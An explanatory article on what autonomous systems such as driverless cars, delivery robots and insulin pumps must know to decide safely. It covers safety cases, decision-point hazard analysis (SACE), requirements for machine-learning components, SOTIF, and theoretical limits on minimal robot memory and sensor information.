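# What an autonomous system must know to decide safely: requirements on data, information and knowledge

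## What do data, information and knowledge mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones that choose their own route, and insulin pumps that adjust a patient's dose. Each acts on what its sensors measure, how its software interprets those measurements, and general facts about the world that its designers built in or that it learned from examples. If any of these is wrong or missing, the system can cause harm even when every part works as built. Engineers therefore set requirements for what the system must know.

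All software takes decisions in a sense, so "autonomous" needs a careful definition. In the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assess the safety of robots, a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is more likely to count as automatic. "Autonomous" is for decisions that a person might otherwise have taken and that require some grasp of the situation, such as telling a person from a lamp-post. The line between automatic and autonomous is not sharp. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, count the Docklands Light Railway in London as an autonomous system, of a kind that has a good safety record, but it runs on tracks that the public cannot easily enter, under a signalling system that controls all the traffic. A car on an ordinary street has neither advantage, and its surroundings are complex, changing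 and only partly observable.

Before such a system goes into service, its developers have to persuade a regulator, a customer or themselves that it is safe. They are seeking assurance, which the York glossary defines as justified confidence in a property. Assurance is not a guarantee, but it requires more than favourable evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, advises trying to make the system misbehave, and suspecting that a search that finds nothing was not thorough enough.

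Developers set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a pattern for such an argument. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support this one. The first is that the system is safe within its operating context, meaning the conditions, tasks and scenarios its developers built it for. The second is that it remains safe if it is outside that context. The first claim depends on a further claim that the system sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario. The developers must also justify their belief that their list of scenarios is complete, so much of a safety case is an argument about what they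 knew when they built the system.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act (SUDA). The system first measures properties of its surroundings. A drone's barometer, for example, measures air pressure. The system then computes properties that the sensor does not measure directly. The drone computes its altitude from the pressure, correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The sensed and derived properties together form the world model, the system's internal representation of its surroundings. The system uses this model to select a course of action, then carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the loop starts again.

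Hawkins and colleagues distinguish understanding from deciding. A mobile robot's understanding includes detecting an object in its way, and it must then decide whether to slow down or change course. For a medical device, classifying the patient's vital signs is understanding, and giving more medication is a decision. Giving no more is also a decision, and the delay can harm the patient. In their view, the decision finally makes the outcome safe or unsafe, even when a mistake in understanding led to that decision.

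The separation matters because the two steps fail differently. McDermid and colleagues include one safety analysis to find errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and another to find decisions that would be wrong even with a perfect world model. Requirements on what the system must know come mostly from the first analysis, because more information would not help a car that correctly detects a cyclist on a roundabout and pulls out anyway.

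### Where the three terms come from

A drone's altimeter illustrates the difference between data, information and knowledge. Its pressure reading is data, a recorded value that has not yet been interpreted. Information is data interpreted to answer a question, such as whether the drone is high enough to clear a building. The altitude is therefore information if a decision depends on it. The relation between pressure and height, with its corrections, is knowledge, which the system or its designers hold to be generally true and use to interpret sensor data. Knowledge in this sense includes physics, traffic law, the habits of pedestrians and the weaknesses of the sensors. Some of it is in the software, and some is only in the designers' heads and documents.

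Other writers use the words differently, and the official definitions don't help much. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) reproduces the entries of an international standard on computing vocabulary, which defines data as a representation of information and information as knowledge with a contextual meaning, so each term depends on the next. The encyclopedia of ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, mentions a survey of 45 researchers that yielded 130 definitions of the three words. Classifying things by their role in a decision avoids circular definitions, but the same number can then be data for one purpose and information for another.

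The systems theorist Russell Ackoff's essay *From Data to Wisdom* (1989) ranked data, information, knowledge, understanding and wisdom in a hierarchy, from data at the bottom to wisdom at the top. Ackoff defined data as symbols that represent observed properties of objects and events. Data become information when someone processes them to answer questions that begin with words such as "who", "where" or "how many". He held that data and information differ in function, not structure. Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions. He thought automata would never have wisdom, and it plays no part in what follows. The hierarchy, usually without the level of understanding, spread through information management textbooks, and by 2007 *The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) described it as "taken-for-granted".

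Frické argued in 2009 that the hierarchy of data, information and knowledge should be abandoned, and ISKO's encyclopedia sets out his reasons. His logical objection is that some information is universal, such as "All rattlesnakes are dangerous", and no number of records of individual snakes entails it. His practical objection is that a pyramid built up from data encourages people to collect data blindly, in the hope that some of it will one day answer a question. It is better to start with a question and look for the data needed to answer it.

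Both objections apply to driverless cars. A developer can record a million pedestrians and still not have derived that pedestrians never exceed a given speed; someone has to propose that as an assumption and defend it. A fleet can also record for years without capturing what a particular decision needs. These objections challenge the pyramid as an account of where knowledge comes from, but not the distinction between its levels. Engineers can use that distinction because a missing measurement may call for another sensor, whereas a wrong interpretation calls for better software and a false general assumption may mean keeping the car off certain roads. *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (Pinto, Dutra and Fonseca, 2023) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night in 2018. According to the paper, the sensors detected the person but identified only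 an "unknown object", which would mean that the car had the data but lacked the information.

### A pedestrian crossing and a parked van

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights on a city street. A van parked just before the crossing hides part of the pavement, and someone may be behind it, about to step out. The car can carry on, slow down or stop. Stopping also carries a risk. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a car that halts for a cyclist who is not there, and point out that an unexpected stop can cause a rear-end collision.

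The car first needs camera images, radar echoes, laser reflections from a lidar, and measurements of its own speed and position. Pinto and colleagues describe five levels of processing, starting with these raw readings. At the second level, software filters the readings, aligns them in space and time, and models how inaccurate they are. At the third, it groups them into objects, and at the fourth it works out details such as each object's shape, colour and position. At the fifth, it analyses how the objects relate to each other over time, so that it can predict where they are going. For example, a cluster of laser reflections becomes an object, the object becomes a stationary van twenty metres ahead, and a moving shape further along the pavement becomes a person who will reach the crossing at about the same time as the car.

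The result is a model of the scene, which has to cover more than the objects in view. Pinto and colleagues say that an automated vehicle must estimate obstacles, the road, the vehicle itself and the environment (such as weather and signs), and they rank dealing with hidden objects among the most complicated tasks in perception. The laser pulses stop at the side of the van, so the car would detect nobody behind the van whether or not somebody was there. The car's belief state, which is what it takes to be true, may therefore differ from the real state of the street.

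The car needs knowledge even to treat the hidden strip of pavement as a possible danger. It must know that vans are opaque, that people walk behind them, and that some step out without looking. It also needs the rule on who gives way, a figure for its own braking distance on a wet road, and the limits of the conditions its developers designed it for, which engineers call the operational design domain.

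Developers have to settle much of this before the car moves. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. On the road, the car can measure the gap and the speeds. Calculating how large the gap must be also requires assumed values for the strongest and weakest braking of the cars and for the friction of the road surface. The developers have to validate these assumptions and record them in the assurance case. The needs at the crossing also divide into what the car can measure on the road and what the developers must establish beforehand.

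| | What the car needs while driving | What its developers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Current images, laser and radar returns; own speed and position | Labelled recordings of crossings, to train and test the software; trials of each sensor in rain and darkness |
| Model of the scene | Positions of van, kerb and crossing; which area is hidden; whether a person is in the car's path or about to enter it | The questions that the model must answer, and the errors in it that would be dangerous |
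| Knowledge of the operating context | Right-of-way rules; braking distance; what vans can hide; whether conditions are still within the design limits | Evidence that these rules and figures hold on the streets where the car will work |

The Safety-Critical Systems Club likewise traces data through a system's specification, verification, training and maintenance as well as its operation, so a fault can enter the data years before it puts anyone at risk. But Hawkins and colleagues concede that an urban street presents too many scenarios for anyone to specify them all in detail. The car will meet scenes that its developers never considered, which is why Dstl expects that some assurance may have to continue while the system is in use.

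### Two kinds of uncertainty

There may be a person behind the van, and another person is standing in full view at the kerb. The car's uncertainty about each is of a different kind.

Someone either is or isn't behind the van, but the car lacks the evidence to tell which. It could get that evidence by creeping forward until its camera has a clear view past the van. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. The camera already has a clear view of the person at the kerb, but that person may step out or wait for reasons that no image contains. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or chance and more evidence of the same kind does not remove it. The random scatter in the lidar's distance readings is also aleatoric.

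Let *p* be the probability that a person waiting at such a kerb steps out within the next second, and suppose that the developers estimate it by watching *n* people who act independently. The standard error of their estimate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). If *p* is, for illustration, 0.3, the error is about 0.046 after 100 people and 0.0046 after 10,000. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more observations reduce it. But the outcome for the next pedestrian, coded as 1 for stepping out and 0 for waiting, has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)), or about 0.46, however many people the developers have watched.

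The words "of the same kind" matter because a sharper camera might show which way the person is looking, and the car could then find out some of what had passed for chance. The border between chance and what the car can find out depends on which measurements the designers have allowed for. This distinction also affects what the car should do. Slowing down to get a better view makes sense for the van, whereas for the person at the kerb the car mainly needs enough room to cope with either outcome.

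Developers have epistemic uncertainty too. If they have never tested the lidar in heavy rain, they do not know how it will perform there, and neither does anyone who reads their safety case. The University of York glossary calls a specific source of such uncertainty an "assurance deficit".

### What a human operator fills in

A human driver copes with the parked van without a list of requirements. McDermid and colleagues observe that people are generally good at open-ended tasks with half-stated goals. Someone told to drive from York to London "fills in" the details on the way. In an autonomous system, a machine must decide those details, and it lacks the understanding of context that people acquire through teaching and growing up. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge in assessing whether an autonomous system is safe.

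Hawkins and colleagues conclude that, without an operator, hazard analysis has to treat the surroundings more systematically and explicitly. Older systems also worked in complex surroundings, but their designers could often rely on an operator to deal with whatever they had not foreseen. An ordinary car's handbook does not need to explain that a parked van can hide a child. For a driverless car, somebody has to write this down, decide what the car must establish about the hidden area before it proceeds, and show that its sensors and software can establish it.

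Machine learning complicates this, because developers train the software on examples instead of stating its objectives directly. Dstl describes the training data as a partial expression of the requirements. A component may well learn from its examples that people emerge from behind vans, and one trained on a very large collection of text and images may learn much more of what drivers know. Developers still need explicit requirements, because they can include learned behaviour in a safety case only if they can identify and test it.

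The insulin pump has the same difficulty in a narrower setting. A nurse who sees an alarming glucose reading from a patient who is sitting up and chatting will probably suspect the sensor. The pump will act on the reading unless its designers anticipated the case and gave it a way to check the reading.

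## How do engineers work out what a decision needs to know?

Someone has to write a requirement before an insulin pump can allow for the possibility that an odd glucose reading is wrong, as a nurse would. The method in SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, works backwards from decisions, since a list of everything a machine ought to know would never end. Analysts find the points where the system must choose, ask what it would need to know to choose safely, and then work out what happens if it is wrong.

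### From a scenario to its questions

Hawkins and colleagues examine one scenario at a time, such as an office robot following a planned path. The analysts define where the scenario starts, often at the event that triggers it, and where it successfully ends, then break it into steps. At some steps, called understanding points, the robot needs a fact about its surroundings, which the analysts phrase as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in its path. At other steps, called decision points, the robot must choose what to do. The analysts also mark every step at which the robot may meet something in its surroundings, including people and objects unrelated to its task.

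For each decision point, engineers list the options. The list is usually short because, as Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid point out in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), the system can control only its speed and direction. A robot that meets an object can carry on at the same speed, carry on more slowly, go round it, or stop and wait.

The analysts then combine the real state of the surroundings with the robot's belief state. The object is either there or not, and the robot either believes it is there or believes it is not, which makes four combinations. With four options for each, there are sixteen cases, of which Hawkins and colleagues print nine. If the object is there and the robot knows it, carrying on leads to a collision and carrying on slowly leads to a milder one. Going round is safe, while stopping may leave the robot blocking the way. If the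 object is there and the robot has missed it, carrying on has the same results, but going round is no longer possible because the robot has no reason to do it. If the path is clear and the robot knows it, carrying on is safe.

The analysts can also grade the outcomes by severity. The same undetected collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make the impact harder because the wheels slip under braking.

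None of the nine printed cases has the robot believing in an object that isn't there. Osborne and colleagues fill this gap in a fuller version of the analysis, which they applied to robots that deliver packages in a university building. Their example concerns blind corners. If a robot wrongly believes that it is approaching one, then carrying on, slowing down or taking another route does no harm, although it points to a bug in the path planning. Stopping is potentially unsafe because it is sudden. The phantom corner therefore gets a requirement of its own: the robot must not falsely detect blind corners. (The paper calls such errors "false negatives", but the usual term for detecting something absent is a false positive.)

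Detecting a person who isn't there is more dangerous on a road, because traffic behind may hit the car when it stops. Hawkins and colleagues rate stopping for an imaginary cyclist as less severe than hitting a real one, but it is still a hazard. A developer therefore cannot make the car safe just by tuning its detector to report a person on the slightest evidence.

### Where false beliefs fit

The analysts write up each dangerous case as a hazardous scenario with three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision. For example, a car is approaching a British roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right, and the car enters. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave out what the car believed, because they regard belief states as only hypothesised causes of a failure.

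The robot's cases show why this makes sense. In two of them the robot hits an object at full speed, once because it didn't detect the object and once because it detected the object but kept going. These are one hazardous scenario with two possible causes. If the analysts wrote the missed detection into the scenario, they could improve the detector, mark the scenario as solved, and still have a robot that drives into objects it has detected. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar failure in an insulin pump, which correctly registers a rise in blood sugar but leaves the infusion rate unchanged.

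A false belief can also be harmless. A robot that is unaware of a blind corner may happen to take another route. Osborne and colleagues record this case as safe but based on a mistaken understanding. Some remedies also don't depend on what the robot believes. One of their requirements is that the building's management system slow robots near blind corners, which works at a permanent corner whether or not the robot knows about it.

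Analysts still have to find out how a dangerous false belief could arise. They can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply a fixed list of guidewords to each part of a design to prompt ideas about what might go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues reinterpret these words for perception. "Less" means detecting fewer objects than there are, "part of" means detecting only part of an object, and "other than" means mistaking an object for something else. They also suggest adding "intermittent", for detections that come and go, and "erroneous but credible", which covers the pump's faulty sensor. Software can easily reject an impossible glucose reading, but a plausible one that is too high could lead to an overdose of insulin.

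### The questions at the crossing

Hawkins and colleagues show how to describe a scenario using the example of a car and a pedestrian approaching a crossing without signals, but they do not apply the decision analysis to it. With the parked van added, the scenario starts when the crossing comes within range of the car's sensors and ends when the car has passed it. The decision point is a little before the crossing, where the car can carry on, slow down or stop. The table applies the method to five questions. The requirements in the table are illustrations, and a real developer would have to add distances, speeds and error rates.

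| Question | Source of the answer | Harm if the car wrongly answers no | Harm if the car wrongly answers yes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a crossing ahead? | Map; camera view of signs and markings | Arrives too fast to give way | Brakes where drivers behind see no reason to | Identify every crossing on the route in time to stop before it |
| Is a person on the crossing or about to step onto it? | Camera, radar and lidar; predicted movement of each person | Hits the person | Stops for nobody and may be hit from behind | Detect such people in time to stop; do not brake hard for people who are not there |
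| Is any pavement beside the crossing hidden from the sensors? | Lidar and camera, compared with a map of what should be visible | Passes the van too fast to stop for someone who steps out | Crawls past an open pavement, tempting drivers behind to overtake | Treat hidden pavement as possibly occupied, and keep to a speed that allows a stop |
| Can the car stop before the crossing? | Its own speed and position; assumed grip of the road | Brakes harder than it needs to | Brakes too late and runs onto the crossing | Calculate stopping distance from the worst grip that the conditions make plausible |
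| Is another vehicle close behind? | Rear-facing radar and cameras | Brakes sharply and the vehicle runs into it | Brakes too gently and stops too late | Brake early to avoid sharp stops, but stop for a person in the path whatever is behind |

The method's true-or-false belief states have no value for "don't know", and the question about hidden pavement addresses this weakness. With the van in the way, the car may well conclude that no person is there, with as much confidence as if it had a clear view. Asking whether the view is blocked lets the car detect that it doesn't know and act on that. Osborne and colleagues met the same problem indoors, where a bag left against a desk can create a temporary blind corner. Their solution is for the robot to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, that it cannot see as far as it normally does at that spot, which also requires information about the building's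 layout.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of questions. Each question has two possible true answers and two possible believed ones, so *k* questions give 4^*k* combinations before the analysts consider any options. The five questions and three options at the crossing give 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 cases. Many are impossible or harmless, and Osborne and colleagues keep the work manageable by dropping safe outcomes before they look for causes. But going through the questions one row at a time can hide conflicts between them. If a person steps out while another car is close behind, braking hard endangers one party, while braking gently endangers the other. The requirement in the last row has to put the person in the road first, which is a judgement about risk that the analysts cannot get from the table.

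### Dividing a requirement among the parts

At this stage, Hawkins and colleagues want the requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the system. For example, the car must stop before the crossing, but developers have not yet decided which component will make it stop. They then divide each requirement level by level. One car design reproduced in the guidance splits first into sensing, control and actuation. Control splits into perception, decision and planning, and perception splits into locating the car, detecting objects and predicting what they will do.

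*2.2.1 Defining requirements for SUDA elements*, guidance from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, asks developers to interpret the requirements for each element, not just assign them, taking account of the conditions it has to work in, such as night or heavy rain. The elements include sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and outside infrastructure. McDermid and colleagues derive requirements on understanding from their safety analysis of the world model, and requirements on deciding from their safety analysis of decisions.

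Suppose the car must stop whenever a person is on the crossing or about to step onto it. The sensors then have to cover the crossing and the pavement on both sides from a distance at which the car can still stop. The understanding software has to pick out each person from the measurements and judge who is about to cross. The deciding software has to stop the car whenever the understanding software identifies such a person, and slow it down when the view is blocked. These requirements depend on each other. At 50 kilometres per hour a car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so each extra tenth the software takes to confirm a person leaves 1.4 metres less for braking, unless the sensors can detect people that much further away. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers often buy their sensors. If a bought sensor cannot meet its requirements, they have to change the design, for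 instance by adding another component, and rewrite the requirements to match.

Some of the original intent can be lost when engineers turn it into requirements. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do are missing. For example, a driver judges whether someone is "about to step onto the crossing" from their posture, a glance, or a ball rolling into the road. The engineer who builds the prediction component needs something that software can calculate, and might write "moving towards the kerb and due to reach it within two seconds". A person already standing at the kerb, waiting for the car to give way, does not meet that definition. The component could pass every test of its requirement, and the car could still drive past that person when it should have stopped.

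Hawkins and colleagues accept that some information will always remain implicit in a high-level requirement, partly because nobody can supply the detail until the design is further along. As a safeguard, they have someone check at each level that the new requirements preserve the meaning of the ones above. Developers must explain why meeting the lower requirement is sufficient for meeting the higher one, not just record that the two are related. The check depends on a serious attempt at this explanation. An engineer who had to explain why "moving towards the kerb" covers everyone about to cross would probably notice that it misses a person standing still.

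### When software learns what a pedestrian is

The word "person" in the crossing table is also a problem, because a machine learning component has no written definition of a person. Shahbeigi and Hawkins survey the research on this problem in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) and report that "pedestrian" is an inherently unspecifiable concept. The people who label the training examples follow their own ideas of what counts as a pedestrian.

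Even one person's idea of what belongs in a category can change over time. The survey describes an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels were consistent. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, so the figure does not transfer directly. But a labeller could well give different labels on different days to someone sitting on the kerb or riding a scooter across the road, and the inconsistency would be hard to find afterwards in the behaviour of the trained software.

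Shahbeigi and Hawkins see partial specification as a practical approach. Developers specify some properties a pedestrian must have, for example by describing the body as a jointed wire frame, and rely on training examples for the rest. How much specification is enough is still an open question, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins expect checks during operation to cover some of what the specification leaves out.

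They found no agreed formal definition of robustness either, although a pedestrian detector has to work in rain as well as in sunshine. One proposal in the survey uses human drivers as the standard. If a driver can still recognise an object after some change to the image, the software should too. This gives developers something to test, but it only covers errors that a person would have avoided with the same image. A car also needs requirements for radar and lidar data, which drivers don't see.

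Measuring performance is no simpler. Two common measures, recall and precision, reflect the two kinds of error in the crossing table. If *TP* is the number of people correctly detected, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of phantoms, recall is *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*) and precision is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*). Missed people lower recall, and phantoms lower precision. According to research that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, high recall does not by itself mean safe operation, and low recall does not necessarily mean unsafe operation. A detector that finds 990 people out of 1,000 has a recall of 0.99 whether the ten it missed were far away or directly in front of the car. The decision analysis helps by identifying the misses that would change a decision.

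The survey's least encouraging finding is about traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from the whole vehicle down to the component that fulfils it. Developers retrain learned components repeatedly, and each retraining can weaken the link between the requirement and the component's behaviour. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions to this problem. They also conclude that neither SACE nor AMLAS, York's companion guidance on machine learning, explains in detail how to write such requirements, judge their quality or show their traceability. Hawkins helped write both, which gives the criticism some weight.

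### Did the analysts ask the right questions?

Everything so far depends on the analysts having listed the right scenarios and the right questions for each. The crossing table's five questions leave out whether the parked van is about to pull out and whether its driver is about to open a door into the road. A car could therefore meet every requirement in the table and still hit that door.

*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) has the same problem in a formal setting. It defines autonomous decisions by reference to a design-time world, the world as the designers have modelled it. In one of its examples, a system makes the wrong decisions because it lacks a relevant aspect of that world. The paper leaves the gap between the design-time world and the real one to later design steps.

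Osborne and colleagues checked their analysis against a full HAZOP of the same tasks. Their analysis had produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the delivery robots and three for the building's management system. The full HAZOP ran to 834 lines and yielded no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but much weaker evidence that it finds every requirement. Both analyses examined the same diagrams of steps, questions and decisions, so both would have missed any question the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues say that a missing element in the description of the surroundings could hide critical interactions. They had tried the method on only one robot system, in a building they could control, and do not yet claim that it works elsewhere.

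SACE requires developers to validate their lists, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest several ways to do it. People with different kinds of experience can review the scenarios, using simulations to help understand them. An independent expert can review the hazardous scenarios and the reasoning behind them. Developers can also simulate other combinations of situation and decision, and compare their scenarios with records from systems already in operation.

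Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Dstl on templates for safety arguments, take a more adversarial approach. They ask assessors to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, and others only undermine the grounds for believing it. For the claim that the crossing analysis is complete, the van door would be a defeater of the first kind. Learning that all the reviewers had worked on the same earlier car would be one of the second kind, since they might all miss what was missed on that car. An assessor can also build a complete counter-case against the system.

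These checks make an omission less likely, but each has a limit. A simulated van will never open its door unless somebody has programmed it to. Records from the road contain events that nobody imagined, but rare events take a long time to turn up, and a new kind of vehicle has few records. Even when a new event appears, analysts still have to work out what the car needed to know. For scenarios that escape every check, Hawkins and colleagues recommend designing the system with duplicate components of different kinds, since the same light would dazzle two identical cameras.

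### A standard that starts from the function

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard better known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), takes a different approach to the same problem. It covers harm that a vehicle may cause even though nothing in it has broken. McDermid and colleagues describe its purpose as showing that the vehicle's normal behaviour is safe. The standard applies when a detector that works as built overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but not when a camera cable breaks.

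In the York analysis, engineers start from a decision and work out what the car needs to know to make it. In SOTIF, they start from the intended function, such as stopping for pedestrians, and look for where it falls short and which conditions would expose the weakness. The standard calls these triggering conditions. Low sun is one example. Hawkins and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle whose cameras measure the distance to the footpath inaccurately in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to it. A decision table would record only that the shuttle's belief was false. A search for triggering conditions would identify the sunlight as the cause, which developers could address with another type of sensor or a limit on when the shuttle may run. Developers using SACE also look for such causes, but at a later stage, when they have chosen the components and can study how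 they fail.

SOTIF also gives more prominence to what developers have not thought of. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) singles out this class of risks as one where open surroundings and artificial intelligence make assurance especially uncertain. But according to McDermid and colleagues, standards of this kind mostly set goals and name assessment methods only in broad terms, so a team that follows SOTIF still needs a procedure for deciding what the car must establish at a crossing. McDermid and colleagues treat SOTIF as compatible with such a procedure. In their scheme, specifying the safety of the intended functionality is part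 of drawing up the York requirements for a driverless car.

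## Is there a minimum of information below which no decision is safe?

A developer can write a sound requirement and still have no way to meet it. If a car's cameras are too coarse to show whether a distant figure is on the kerb or in the road, no software can work it out from the images. Roboticists have tried to find such limits. Some study how little a robot can remember and still do its task, and others study the best that any software could do with a given sensor.

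### Why a full belief is enough, and usually too much

Decision theorists treat the car's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the car cannot see directly. When the car chooses an action, the state changes with known probabilities. The car then receives a reward and a sensor reading, which depends on the new state, also with known probabilities. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The car aims to maximize its expected total reward.

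The car can base its decision only on its history of actions and readings. It can condense that history into a belief, which in this theory is a probability for every possible state, whereas the York analysis used only true or false. Suppose the car assigns a 10% chance to someone standing behind the parked van, equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden strip of pavement. It creeps forward until it can see half the strip, and nobody is there. By Bayes' rule the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5.3%. The calculation uses only the old belief, the car's movement and the new reading.

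The car needs only its belief to make the best possible choice. If two cars arrive at the same belief through different histories, any plan has the same expected reward for both, because the future depends only on the present state. The same plan is therefore best for both, and remembering more of the history would not help either car.

A full belief is also far more than most tasks require. If a person may or may not be standing in each of 20 places, there are 2²⁰ combinations, over a million, and a full belief assigns a probability to each. The car only has to choose between carrying on, slowing down and stopping. If it should stop whenever the chance of a person in its path exceeds 5%, it makes no difference whether the chance is 30% or 60%.

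The car must keep enough information to update its estimate later as well as to choose now, so a note of whether the estimate is above or below 5% is not enough. If one car's estimate is 4% and another's is 0.1%, both have the note "below". Each then gets a reading that multiplies the odds of a person by ten, which raises the estimates to about 29% and 1%. The first car should now stop and the second should carry on, but both have the same note, so they can't tell which to do from it.

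### How small can a robot's brain be?

Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, turn this into a general theory. They call whatever the robot retains from its history an information state. The term comes from game theory, where it refers to what a player knows in a game with hidden information, not to a number of bits. A rule that assigns an information state to every history is "sufficient" if any two histories with the same information state still share one after the same action and the same reading. The robot can then update its information state without consulting the history. The full belief meets this condition, but the note "below 5%" does not.

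Sufficiency in this sense is easy to achieve. A robot that assigns the same state to every history passes the test, since there is nothing to update, but it can't do anything useful. The information states must also distinguish between histories when the task or plan requires it, for instance because they call for different actions. A rule for assigning states is minimal if it meets both requirements and no coarser rule does. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle, 2022) describes a minimal sufficient system as one from which nothing can be removed without making the task unsolvable.

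For a given set of distinctions, such a minimum always exists if the information states update deterministically, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. Sakcak and colleagues use this to show that any plan which works on full histories has a smallest "brain" that can run it. But this holds for each plan separately, so two plans for the same task may need different brains, and neither has to be a reduced version of the other.

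One example is a robot in a ring-shaped space divided into regions by gates. Each region has one red gate and one green gate, and the robot's only sensor detects the colour of each gate it passes through. An observer who sees only the sequence of colours wants to know whether the robot keeps going round in the same direction. The colours alternate if it does, but a colour repeats if the robot turns back, because it crosses the same gate again.

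Recording only whether the sequence is consistent so far is not sufficient. The sequences red–green and red–green–red are both consistent, but if the next gate is green, the robot has turned back in the first case and not in the second. The minimal observer has four information states: no gate yet, last gate red, last gate green, and direction broken. These states do not include a map, the number of gates, or whether the robot is going clockwise.

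The robot itself needs even less information to keep going round if it has one way of moving that passes only through red gates and another that passes only through green ones. It switches between the two after each gate. Three information states are enough, including the starting state.

Sakcak and colleagues consider a robot that starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor. It doesn't know the length of either leg, and its sensor reports only when something blocks its way. They prove that to work out exactly where it is, the robot must keep track of every combination of position and corridor consistent with its history. If it just had to reach the far end, it could go right until blocked and then up until blocked, remembering only which leg it was on. The corridor and sensor are the same in both cases, so the difference in what the robot must know comes entirely from the task.

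In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) apply the question to the sensors of robots without memory, which turn each reading directly into an action. Such a robot cannot follow a plan if the same reading can occur in two situations where the plan calls for different actions. At the crossing, a car without memory therefore cannot follow the plan "stop only if someone is behind the van", but it can follow "slow down whenever a van blocks the view".

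A minimum of this kind is a poor target for a safety engineer. Suppose the three-state robot passes a red gate and its sensor wrongly reports green. It will look for a red gate, go back through the one it has just crossed, and continue round the wrong way. The four-state observer would have detected the error from two greens in a row, but the three-state robot has discarded the information needed to do so. Finding the minimal system also remains a practical problem, which Sakcak and colleagues describe as an open algorithmic challenge.

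### A ceiling on what any software can achieve

The robot-brain theory is about whether a plan is certain to accomplish its task. With noisy sensors there is often no such plan, and the useful question is how well the robot can do on average. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) was prompted by the dispute between Tesla, which favoured cameras alone for driverless cars, and Waymo, which uses many kinds of sensor. The dispute raised the question of whether a camera-only car has a minimum collision rate that no software could lower. The paper does not settle the dispute, but it gives a method for calculating such limits and applies it to smaller problems.

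Their calculation uses two quantities. One is *R*₀, the best average score the robot could get with its sensor switched off, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes the task. The other is *I*, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state of the world, which is the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The task-relevant information potential is then the largest *p* between 0 and 1 for which

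*p* log₂(*p*/*R*₀) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *R*₀)) ≤ *I*.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is zero when *p* equals *R*₀ and grows as *p* rises above *R*₀. By the theorem, no decision rule can have an average score higher than this *p* on a single decision. This holds for a neural network of any size, trained by any method.

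To see why, suppose the robot receives its readings from another robot's sensor in an unrelated scene. The readings look normal but have no connection with what is in front of the robot, so it cannot do better than *R*₀. The mutual information measures how much the real situation differs from this one, and that difference limits how far apart the robot's scores in the two situations can be.

A ceiling near 1 can therefore come from an informative sensor or from a task that is easy even without a sensor. For a series of decisions, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last one, adding the ceiling for the later steps to the reward of each earlier step.

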